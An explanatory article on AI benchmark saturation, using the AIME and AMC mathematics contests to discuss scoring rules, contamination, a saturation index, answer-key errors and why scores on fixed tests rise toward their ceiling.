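# Benchmark saturation and yearly refreshed tests: the case of the AIME and AMC

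## What are AI benchmarks, and what are the AMC and AIME?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks, called items, can be chemistry questions, software faults or mathematics problems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders often have little other evidence of how fast the field is moving. But scores on any one benchmark tend to rise until the best models are all near the top and the test can no longer distinguish them, which researchers call saturation.

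One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. School mathematics contests already do this, for reasons unrelated to AI. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the harder exam they lead to, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), have new questions every year. AI researchers have used the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams as benchmarks in turn.

### From answers to a score

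In the first problem of one of the 2022 AIME papers, for example, two quadratic polynomials, P and Q, have leading coefficients 2 and −2, and both graphs pass through the points (16, 54) and (20, 53). The task is to find P(0) + Q(0). Bajnok (2024) explains in *Engaging Students Through Math Competitions* that adding the polynomials first is quicker than working out each one. The squared terms cancel, so the sum is a straight line through (16, 108) and (20, 106), and its value at zero is 116.

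A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. To test one, an evaluator sends it the problem and asks for the final answer in a marked box. A grading program compares the number in the box with the correct answer, 116, and gives credit only for a match, however good the reasoning. The model's accuracy is the share of problems it solves. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a public collection of ready-made AI tests, grades the thirty problems of the two 2026 exams this way. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 23 of them, an accuracy of 76.7 per cent with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of 7.9 percentage points.

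Models answer with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Evaluators therefore run the test several times and report the average as pass@1, meaning accuracy on a single attempt. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on newly released mathematics contests, collects four answers to every problem. A model that gets a problem right three times out of four earns three quarters of a point for it.

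Other scoring rules give higher numbers for the same model on the same problems. OpenAI's announcement of the model o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports an average of 11.1 out of 15 on the 2024 AIME papers with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the average to 12.5, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 13.9. A benchmark score therefore means little without its scoring rule. Grading errors matter too, because one problem in a test of thirty is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Balunovic and colleagues check their answer-reading program against a second AI model and inspect the response by hand where the two disagree.

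A static benchmark keeps the same items after release. One example is MATH, whose 12,500 problems come from the AMC 10, the AMC 12, the AIME and other contests, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset*. A refreshed (or dynamic) benchmark adds or replaces items over time, as MathArena does whenever a contest publishes a new paper. The AIME is a refreshed benchmark if an evaluator moves to the new papers each February, and a static one if they are still using "AIME 2024" in 2026.

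The distinction matters because a model may already have been trained on a test's problems. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no new material entered its training data. If that date is 31 December 2025, the training data cannot include the AIME problems of February 2026, but it may well include the 2025 problems and their solutions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data or in the data that developers use to tune and select it. If the training data includes a web page that works through the polynomial problem and arrives at 116, any test containing that problem is contaminated. Contamination through tuning and selection is easier to overlook. A developer who trains ten variants of a model and releases whichever does best on the 2025 AIME has used the test to choose the model, even if no variant was trained on its problems.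 Balunovic and colleagues count both cases as contamination.

### The competitions

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the contests. *CAMC Examines America* (Maurer, 1986) traces them to 1950, when the association's New York section set a local examination for high schools. More than 300,000 students now take part each year, according to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*. The AMC 10 is for students in grade 10 or below, and the AMC 12 is for those in grade 12 or below. The AMC 8, for younger students, is little used in AI testing. High scorers on the AMC 10 and AMC 12 go on to the AIME, and high scorers on the AIME go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

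| | AMC 10 and AMC 12 | AIME | USAMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| Time | 75 minutes | 3 hours | 9 hours over two days |
| Form of answer | One of five options | Whole number from 0 to 999 | Written proof |
| Versions each year | A and B | I and II | One |
| Dates in 2026 | 5 and 13 November | 5 and 11 February | 21 and 22 March |

The competition year starts in autumn, so students qualify for the early 2027 AIME through the November 2026 AMC contests. The AMC 12 covers the whole high-school curriculum except calculus, and the AMC 10 also leaves out trigonometry and the more advanced algebra and geometry. Students may not use calculators in any of the contests.

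A correct answer on the AMC 10 or 12 earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns 0, for a maximum of 150. The instructions in the exam booklet *2016AMC12 B* (2016) give these figures, and AoPS Wiki's *2025 AMC 12A Problems* gives the same ones for last year's paper. The points for a blank discourage guessing. A blind guess among five options earns 1.2 points on average, less than a blank, and guessing raises a student's average score only if they can rule out at least two options.

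The AIME has no answer choices, so a blind guess has one chance in a thousand. Its questions are also much harder, though they vary in difficulty. The polynomial problem above is a typical opening problem, and Bajnok, who became director of the AMC programme in 2017, notes that solving the easiest problems quickly gives students who are short of time a big advantage. About 6,000 students earn an invitation each year through their AMC scores. The MAA gives the AIME I on the main date and the AIME II on an alternate date for those who cannot attend the first, and it disqualifies anyone who takes both. AI evaluators usually combine the two papers into one thirty-problem test.

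The MAA bases admission to the USAMO, and to the USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad for younger students, on the AMC score plus a multiple of the AIME score. The multiple is 20 on the MAA's page about its invitational contests, but its general policy page still gives an older figure of 10. Around 600 students received invitations to the two olympiads in 2026, according to the MAA. The best of them attend a summer training programme, from which the MAA picks the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. From the USAMO upwards, the contests ask for proofs, which need a trained reader to check them.

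### Who writes the problems, and when they become public

Four editorial boards produce the exams. Their members, nearly 180 people by Bajnok's count, include university mathematicians, school teachers, people from industry and undergraduates. They propose problems, review and rate all the submissions, choose which ones go into each exam, and edit the wording and the solutions. Maurer, who chaired the competitions committee in the 1980s, wrote that problems had to be "fresh, interesting, instructive", of varying difficulty and completely unambiguous, and that most exams took two years to prepare.

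The boards write new problems for practical reasons as well as taste. Bajnok (2024) points out in *The AMC* that anyone can find the full library of past problems and solutions on the website of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an organisation that runs forums and courses for young mathematicians. Students prepare by working through this library, and the MAA encourages them to. If the boards reused an old problem, they would reward students who remembered it. Contamination in AI models raises the same concern, which contest organisers were dealing with decades before language models existed.

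The MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* prohibits discussing the problems online or in any public forum until 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the day after the contest. Schools may then return the booklets to students, and the problems can spread freely, with solutions soon following. The MAA also forbids early discussion of its other contests.

### Why AI researchers turned to the AIME

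By 2024, leading models did so well on older mathematics benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that these tests no longer distinguished between them, as OpenAI explained in its o1 announcement. OpenAI used the AIME instead, on which its previous model, GPT-4o, solved an average of fewer than two of the fifteen problems.

The AIME first appealed as a benchmark because it is difficult. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, places AIME problems between 2 and 6 on a rough ten-point scale that runs from simple word problems to the hardest question any high-school contest has set. This range is useful because even a weak model can solve some problems, while a strong one may still miss others. Balunovic and colleagues also tried the popular but easier Kangaroo competition, and dropped it because existing models had already saturated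 it.

The AIME also had advantages in cost and openness, since its problems cost evaluators nothing and anyone can rerun the test. Writing hard new problems is expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions across dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. FrontierMath's developers keep most of the problems in their research-level test private to prevent contamination, and Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders therefore cannot fully check the results. AIME problems are free to read, but that does not make them free of copyright. By January 2025, Hugging Face had taken down the MATH dataset, which it hosted, after a copyright notice from AoPS, according to Inspect Evals' *MATH*.

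Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a short program can check it. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models were very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as problems with one numerically correct answer. But a model can reach the right number by recognising a pattern or trying every case, and the program will still mark the answer correct. Grading proofs takes much more work than grading thirty integers. Balunovic and colleagues had two human judges mark every solution.

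The AIME also has human scores to compare with AI results, and few AI benchmarks have a reference group as large or as motivated. Balunovic and colleagues put the top 1 per cent of participants in the 2025 AIME at 84.4 per cent, or between 12 and 13 problems out of 15. Participants qualify through the AMC, so they are already a selected group. Comparisons between models and students are loose, however. OpenAI wrote that a score of 13.9 would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country, but o1 got that score with 1,000 attempts at each problem, whereas a student has three hours and submits one answer to each. With a single attempt per problem, which is closer to what a student faces, o1 scored 11.1.

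The AIME differed from other hard, public, machine-checkable problem sets in its promise of originality. The organisers vet their problems to make sure nothing similar has appeared before, and Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena on the idea that recurring contests therefore supply a stream of problems no existing model has seen. Each contest paper soon loses this advantage, because any model trained after the contest may have read it. The next winter's paper restores the advantage, at least against memorised answers. But it doesn't stop models from getting better at this kind of mathematics, and the boards write for teenagers, whose abilities change little from year to year. Is yearly replacement enough to keep a test informative under those conditions?

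## When does a benchmark count as saturated?

Whether replacing a test every year keeps it informative depends on how saturation is defined. Vals AI's *AIME*, a public table of model scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers, carries a notice that the company no longer runs the test on new models because performance has saturated. In the table's last update, on 16 April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with 98.13 per cent. Few people would dispute that this test is saturated, but researchers use the term for three different conditions: models have reached human level, they have passed some fixed score, or the test no longer separates the best models. A test can meet one of these conditions well before another.

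### Three definitions

Human performance is the most intuitive standard for saturation, but the AIME shows why it works badly. Vals AI puts the median student score between 4 and 6 out of 15, or 27 to 40 per cent. Of the 96 models in its table, 69 score above that range, from 41 to 98 per cent. The median-student standard would therefore have counted the test as saturated while these models' scores still differed by more than 50 points. Using the top 1 per cent of students instead would raise the threshold to about 84 per cent. Many benchmarks also have no human scores, or have scores that different researchers collected in different ways.

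A fixed score is easier to apply. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) takes this approach to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Several leading models score above 90 per cent on it, and the study concludes that MMLU has become less useful for comparing them. But how well scores above 90 per cent separate models depends on the length of the test. Two models at 91 and 93 per cent differ by 200 answers on a test of 10,000 questions, but by less than one answer on a test of thirty. The same study notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. This may be a sign that the test is saturated, but the study warns that developers may also leave out a score for reasons of cost or marketing.

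Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, choose the third definition, "the loss of reliable discriminative power among state-of-the-art models". They wanted a definition that needs no human baseline, works with different kinds of score, and lets anyone using the same table of results reach the same verdict. They also wanted it to apply only to the best models at the time, because a test that is useless for comparing those models may still work well for weaker ones.

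*SimGuide* (2026), for example, compares several methods of supplying planning agents with a user's preferences. It ran the same five comparisons on three models, using the same tasks each time. The test separated the methods in all five comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, but in only three on GPT-4o and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Akhtar and colleagues set two conditions for saturation. The top models must have statistically indistinguishable scores, and those scores must be close to the highest the test allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. LiveBench, a general test that its developers update regularly, was stagnated when they examined it, because the leading models were about one percentage point apart but scored only around 79 per cent. Scores on a stagnated test can spread out again when someone finds a better way to build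 or train models. In conference slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. Evaluators who mistake stagnation for saturation may therefore discard a test that can still measure progress.

### Building the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1. They calculate it using only the number of questions and the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, written as fractions. The Vals AI table covers 60 questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.9813 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 fifth at 0.9667.

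The first step is to estimate how much each score could vary by chance. For a score *s* on a test of *n* questions, the standard error is

SE(*s*) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n*ₑ ), where *n*ₑ = *n*^0.5

In the textbook formula for the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues replace *n*, the number of questions, with a smaller effective size, *n*ₑ, which by default is the square root of *n*. Sixty questions then count as about 7.7, and the standard error is about 0.049 for the first model and 0.064 for the fifth.

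The second step combines these into the standard error of the difference between the two scores:

SE(difference) = √( SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)² )

For the AIME table this comes to about 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points.

Next comes the normalised range, *R*, which expresses the gap between first and fifth place as a multiple of that standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE(difference)

The gap is 0.0146, less than one question in sixty. *R* is therefore about 0.18, which means the gap is less than a fifth of the typical chance error.

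The last step converts *R* into the index:

Index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have identical scores, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. For the AIME it is about 0.97, which is in the highest of the five bins Akhtar and colleagues use. The table below lists the bins with examples from their study, and adds the corresponding values of *R*.

| Saturation | Index | *R* | Example |
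|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | Up to 0.32 | MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems (0.92) |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 | LiveCodeBench, a programming test (0.77) |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 | TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions (0.55) |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 | Humanity's Last Exam (0.22) |
| Very low | Below 0.01 | Above 2.15 | |

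Other researchers have begun to use the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to seven writing benchmarks with the same default settings and bins, so it matters how much the results depend on those defaults.

### How much the settings matter

The saturation labels depend heavily on the exponent applied to the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 to stop the number of questions from dominating the result. This is partly reasonable, because leaderboards also differ in their prompts and grading, and adding questions does not remove that noise. But no statistical principle singles out the square root. With the textbook exponent of 1, the AIME index drops from 0.97 to 0.78, which moves it from "very high" to "high". The change is much larger for MATH-500, where the first and fifth models scored 99.2 and 98.2 per cent. Its index drops from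 0.92 to about 0.14, which moves it from "very high" to "low".

When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with other settings, only 18 to 48 per cent of their 60 benchmarks stayed in the same bin, depending on the setting, but the order from most to least saturated was stable. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for deciding whether either one is saturated. The same caution applies to any count of saturated benchmarks, including the study's own figure of 29 out of 60.

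The way saturation is calculated also makes a short test look saturated sooner. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the standard error takes sixteen times as many questions, instead of four times as many under the textbook formula. On a 60-question test with the leader at 98.13 per cent, the fifth model would have to score as low as 82 per cent before the saturation label became "low".

The middle of the Vals AI table shows that a "very high" saturation label can mean little on a test as short as the AIME. The models in places 50 to 54 scored between 76.9 and 70.6 per cent. If those five had been the best models, the AIME's index would have been 0.92, still "very high", even though the leader missed almost a quarter of the questions. Sixty questions are too few to separate models with similar abilities, so one could defend this result. But the test has had that weakness since it first appeared,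 and the remedy is more questions, not the harder questions needed when models have outgrown a test.

The index also does not measure how close the scores are to the ceiling, so a reader has to look at the scores as well. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, whose leaders score near 79 per cent, has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, whose leaders score near 99 per cent. The term *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when *s* is one half, so the same gap between two models produces a higher index in the middle of the scale than near the top. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can reflect stagnation, and that stagnation is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice because good estimates of noise and of ceilings are rare.

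The bins also fit poorly with the statistical test in the same study. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as tied, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, when *R* is below 1.96. That corresponds to an index above about 0.02, which covers nearly all of the "low" bin. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the top five models span 11.4 percentage points and *R* is 1.23. Akhtar and colleagues say this benchmark has strong discriminative power, yet by their own test the first and fifth models are tied. With an exponent of 1 instead of the square root, *R* would be about 8.7 and the models would not be tied, so the square root seems too severe for large tests.

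Even so, the AIME counts as saturated. Its index is at least "high" with either exponent, and the leading model scores within two percentage points of perfect.

### When the ceiling is below 100 per cent

Even a model that solves every question correctly may not get a perfect score, because the answer key may be wrong or a question may be ambiguous or lack needed information. If the key has wrong answers for ten questions in a hundred, such a model scores 90 per cent. A model that scores 95 per cent on the same test has reproduced some of the key's errors, either by chance or because it has seen the key.

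*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors of this kind in a multiple-choice version of the word-problem set GSM8K. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. The researchers used it to find questions with suspicious answer patterns, then read those questions themselves. The correct answer to one question is 240, which is not among the options. The multiple-choice version had copied a wrong answer from the original key, so a model could earn the point only by choosing that wrong answer.

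Harder tests are more likely to contain such errors, because fewer people can check the answers. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's research-level mathematics test. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before it entered the test, but Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later assumed an error rate of 10 per cent, which looked cautious because Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of problems.

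Both figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. After human checking, it released a second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

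The audit changes how the earlier scores should be read. If all 147 faults had denied credit for a correct answer, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent on the original version. If only the faults that the May review called fatal, which affected about a third of the problems, had done so, the figure would be about 67 per cent. The website Tech Jack Solutions gives a score of 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the three easier tiers before the correction. That score was perhaps 6 to 15 points below the real ceiling, rather than the 48 points implied by a ceiling of 100 per cent.

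Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's own posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The faulty problems had compressed the range of scores without much effect on the order of the models. This also strengthens the objection to private tests, since the mathematicians best placed to notice a wrong answer could not see most of the questions.

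An easier mathematics test has needed repairs on a similar scale. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed Omni-MATH, a large collection of olympiad-style problems. They edited 647 problems, or 14.6 per cent, and marked 247 as non-standard. Omni-MATH uses an AI model to grade answers, and they also found that this model's mistakes can hide real differences between the models it grades.

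Faulty questions make it hard to tell saturation from stagnation. Suppose the best models all score about 60 per cent on a test. If the questions they miss are too hard for them, the test has stagnated, and better models will score higher. If those questions are broken, the test is saturated at 60 per cent, and no model will ever do much better by solving problems correctly. The scores look the same in both cases, so the only way to tell which it is is to work through the missed questions.

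There is little reason to doubt the AIME on this point, since its answers are easy to grade and its editorial boards vet every problem. Vals AI left out the diagrams that accompany a few questions, but judged that the text contained all the necessary information. It ran each model eight times on each year's problems, and the leading model, at 98.13 per cent, missed an average of about one question in sixty. That model can therefore have got at most one question wrong every time, so the practical ceiling is close to 100 per cent and the AIME is saturated rather than stagnated.

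## Why do fixed tests drift towards their ceiling?

Leading models went from failing most AIME problems to solving nearly all of them within about two years. Scores on many other tests have climbed just as quickly. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues noted in *Dynabench* (2021) that models once took decades to match human performance on a benchmark, but now often do so within a few years. When researchers released GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, in 2018, they thought it was beyond the methods of the time, but it saturated within a year. SuperGLUE, a replacement meant to last longer, saturated even faster, according to a 2023 update on Contextual AI's blog.

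Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and image processing and had enough data to trace 1,079 score histories. In 460, the best score kept growing, and in 241 it stayed flat and then jumped. In the other 378, about 35 per cent, it came close to its final level early and then barely moved. A plateau like this can result from saturation, stagnation or researchers losing interest, and it is impossible to tell which from the score histories alone. Ott and colleagues also estimate that their database held only about a third of all record-setting results.

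More recently, Deveci and Ataman found in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) that at least one of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google language model families had passed 80 per cent on 27 of 52 benchmarks. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024.

These surveys show how common saturation is, but not what causes it. There are four plausible mechanisms: real gains in ability, contamination, repeated selection on the same test, and training on the same type of task. They differ in what would happen to scores if an evaluator replaced every problem with a new one of the same type and difficulty.

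### Four ways for a score to rise

Models may simply be getting better, while the test has a highest possible score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, offer a simple formula that illustrates the effect:

accuracy = Φ( (*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1) )

Here *s* is the model's skill, *μ* is the average difficulty of the items, *σ* measures how much their difficulty varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 1, models with skills of 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 50, 76, 92 and 98 per cent. Each equal step in skill adds fewer points, first 26, then 16, then 6. Scores therefore bunch together near the top even if skill rises steadily and no model has seen any of the problems before. A new set of problems with the same *μ* and *σ* would give the same scores.

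Contamination works differently, because a remembered answer does not help on a new problem. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a test's problems unaided and also remembers the answers to a quarter of them, easy and hard alike. It gets that quarter right from memory and solves 60 per cent of the rest, for a total score of 70 per cent. On new problems its score falls back to 60 per cent. In general the drop is *c*(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of problems the model remembers and *a* is its unaided accuracy. If the model could solve 95 per cent of the problems unaided, the same contamination would add only 1.25 points, because it could already solve most of the problems it remembers.

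Repeatedly selecting models by their scores on the same test favours lucky ones. Suppose a developer picks the best of ten variants by their AIME scores, and all ten have a true accuracy of 70 per cent. The standard error on thirty problems is 8.4 percentage points, so if the scores are independent, the best one will on average be about 13 points too high. The winner would score around 83 per cent on the old problems and 70 on new ones. On a test of 10,000 questions, the winner's score would be only about 0.7 points too high. Both effects are smaller in practice because variants of one model make many of the same mistakes.

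The fourth mechanism is training on tasks of the same type. A developer can train a model on thousands of old or artificial contest problems without including any from the test, much as students work through past AIME papers. The model gets better at this type of problem, so its score holds up even on a newly written set. But that score may overstate how good the model is at other mathematics.

| Source of the higher score | Does the gain carry over to new problems of the same type and difficulty? | Does it carry over to a different test of the same ability? |
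|---|---|---|
| Real gains in ability | Yes | Yes |
| Contamination | No | No |
| Repeated selection (the lucky part) | No | No |
| Training on the type of task | Yes | Partly or not at all |

### What the ImageNet retest found

Machine learning researchers had long worried about repeated selection. They had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on two popular test sets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, and many suspected that part of the progress was an illusion. To test this, Recht and colleagues built new versions of both sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then ran old and new classifiers on the new sets.

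Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Chance cannot explain this, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. The ranking of the models barely changed. The newest models lost the least, but if repeated selection had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came out of the most rounds of tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while one of the weaker ones fell from 85.6 to 73.1. Across all models, each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test to about 1.1.

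The scale exaggerates this advantage because models near the ceiling lose fewer points when a test gets harder. Inverting the Φ in the formula above corrects for this. On the resulting scale, these two CIFAR-10 models each lost about 0.45 units, as expected from a uniformly harder set of images. On ImageNet, the best model lost 0.36 units and AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, lost 0.31, so selection may have had a small effect there.

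Recht and colleagues think the new images were indeed harder. They had asked paid workers to pick out the images that matched each category, and classifiers did worse on images that fewer workers had picked. Using only correctly labelled images from the same pool, they put together three versions of the new ImageNet test:

| How they chose the images | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
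|---|---|
| Matching the original test's pick rates | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70 per cent of workers | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice thus changed accuracy by about 14 points. Comparisons of old and new problems have to account for this, because a lower score on the new problems may only mean that they are harder.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their retest could not rule out tuning that had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the ranking would look just as stable. Ruling this out takes two sets of items drawn at random from one pool, so that they differ in difficulty only by chance. The competition website Kaggle splits each test at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*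 (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two parts in 120 competitions. Even among the top entries, public scores were typically less than one point higher than private scores.

This is good evidence that people can reuse a large test many times without much harm. It is less reassuring for the AIME, which has only thirty problems a year. The four most popular competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined in detail had between about 3,000 and 530,000 public test items, and one of the few outliers had only 90. Hiding the problems does not remove the risk, because developers learn something about the test from each score. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the creators of the puzzle test ARC-AGI suspected overfitting to its private tasks after about 10,000 evaluations in four years of competitions.

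Both studies also come from a time when researchers usually knew what their models had trained on. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that language models train on huge collections of web text, so evaluators neither know nor control what is in the training data. The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle therefore counts against heavy overfitting through selection, but has little bearing on contamination or training for the task.

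### Training for the type of problem

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much task training matters for language models. They tested 56 models on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the word-problem set GSM8K. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models trained with the same amount of computing power.

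They then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Giving the extra training only to older models produced a lead about as large as the original. Most of the apparent progress at a given level of computing power seems to have come from better preparation for this kind of test. But models trained with more computing power still scored higher after the extra training, so task training does not explain all of the rise in scores.

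Memorised questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also looked at two other tests, including HellaSwag, which tests common sense. In the usual version, evaluators check which of several endings a model gives the highest probability, and the newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, a large lead appeared. Memorising the questions should have helped in both versions, whereas practice with the multiple-choice format would help only in the rewritten one.

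In practice, contamination and task training overlap. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test problem but teach a model how to solve it. They searched the publicly released training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. Developers try to filter test problems out of their training data, but none of the standard filters the researchers tried caught more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

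They also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a test and then measured its accuracy on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, even when the duplicates were exact copies. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the half it had trained on and 9 on the other. An evaluator who switched to new problems would therefore have seen no drop on MuSR and a drop of only about 8 points on MBPP.

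The model did not improve on a related detective-story test, which suggests that these gains were narrow rather than improvements in real ability. But the test may have been too hard to reveal an improvement, since Olmo 3 scored only 28 per cent, close to the 24 per cent expected from guessing.

The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that models have overfitted to the first two versions of ARC-AGI, "accidentally or intentionally". Official scores come from private tasks, which should prevent memorisation, but the report argues that these tasks are too similar to the public ones. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how such overfitting could happen. A developer asks a model to invent tasks like the public ones and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, trains the model on its successful reasoning, and repeats this until it has covered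 millions of tasks. A new private task will then closely resemble something the model has practised.

The Foundation's direct evidence is weaker than its argument. ARC-AGI tasks represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that training contributed to its score. The method itself needs only a supply of similar problems and a reliable way to check answers, and contest mathematics with whole-number answers provides both.

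### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues studied which kinds of test saturate. They started with the 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports. A search of highly cited papers added two more. They dropped tests that involved images, had unclear scoring or lacked up-to-date results, then added some multilingual, templated and open-ended tests to compare different designs. The final 60 tests include the 2025 AIME. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each test.

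Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated on the team's saturation index, 14 of them very highly. The team then tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Hypothesis: faster saturation for | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | More saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
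| Tests that humans did not write | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-curated tests less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones too recent to judge |
| Tests with fixed answer options | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | All 60 | More saturated with age; no clear effect of use after allowing for age |
| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

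Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and number of questions matter most to whether it saturates, and that private questions, open-ended answers and varied wording do not reliably prevent saturation. They attribute the effect of age to years of exposure, during which developers keep optimising for the same benchmark.

But the evidence for an age effect is weak. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If the three age groups were of roughly equal size, two or three benchmarks would explain the whole difference. The sample may understate the trend, however. Deveci and Ataman observed that developers often stop reporting a test once they do well on it, and the study could not include saturated old tests without recent results.

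Even a firm link between a test's age and its saturation would not show that exposure was the cause. People who wrote tests in 2019 were trying to challenge the models of 2019, so older tests are often easier, and real progress alone would saturate them first. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same models on new problems of equal difficulty, and a survey of leaderboards cannot provide that comparison. Tests with known flaws are also more saturated, but this too may be because of their age. They are about 20 months older on average, and researchers have had more time to find their flaws.

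The link with test size is partly built into the index, because longer tests have smaller standard errors. If the first model scores 90 per cent and the fifth 85, the index is 0.89 for a test of 100 questions and 0.32 for a test of 10,000. The index is right to reflect that longer tests separate models better, but this was predictable without studying 60 benchmarks. The built-in link also makes it less impressive that Akhtar and colleagues' statistical model, which combines all the factors, fits the data closely.

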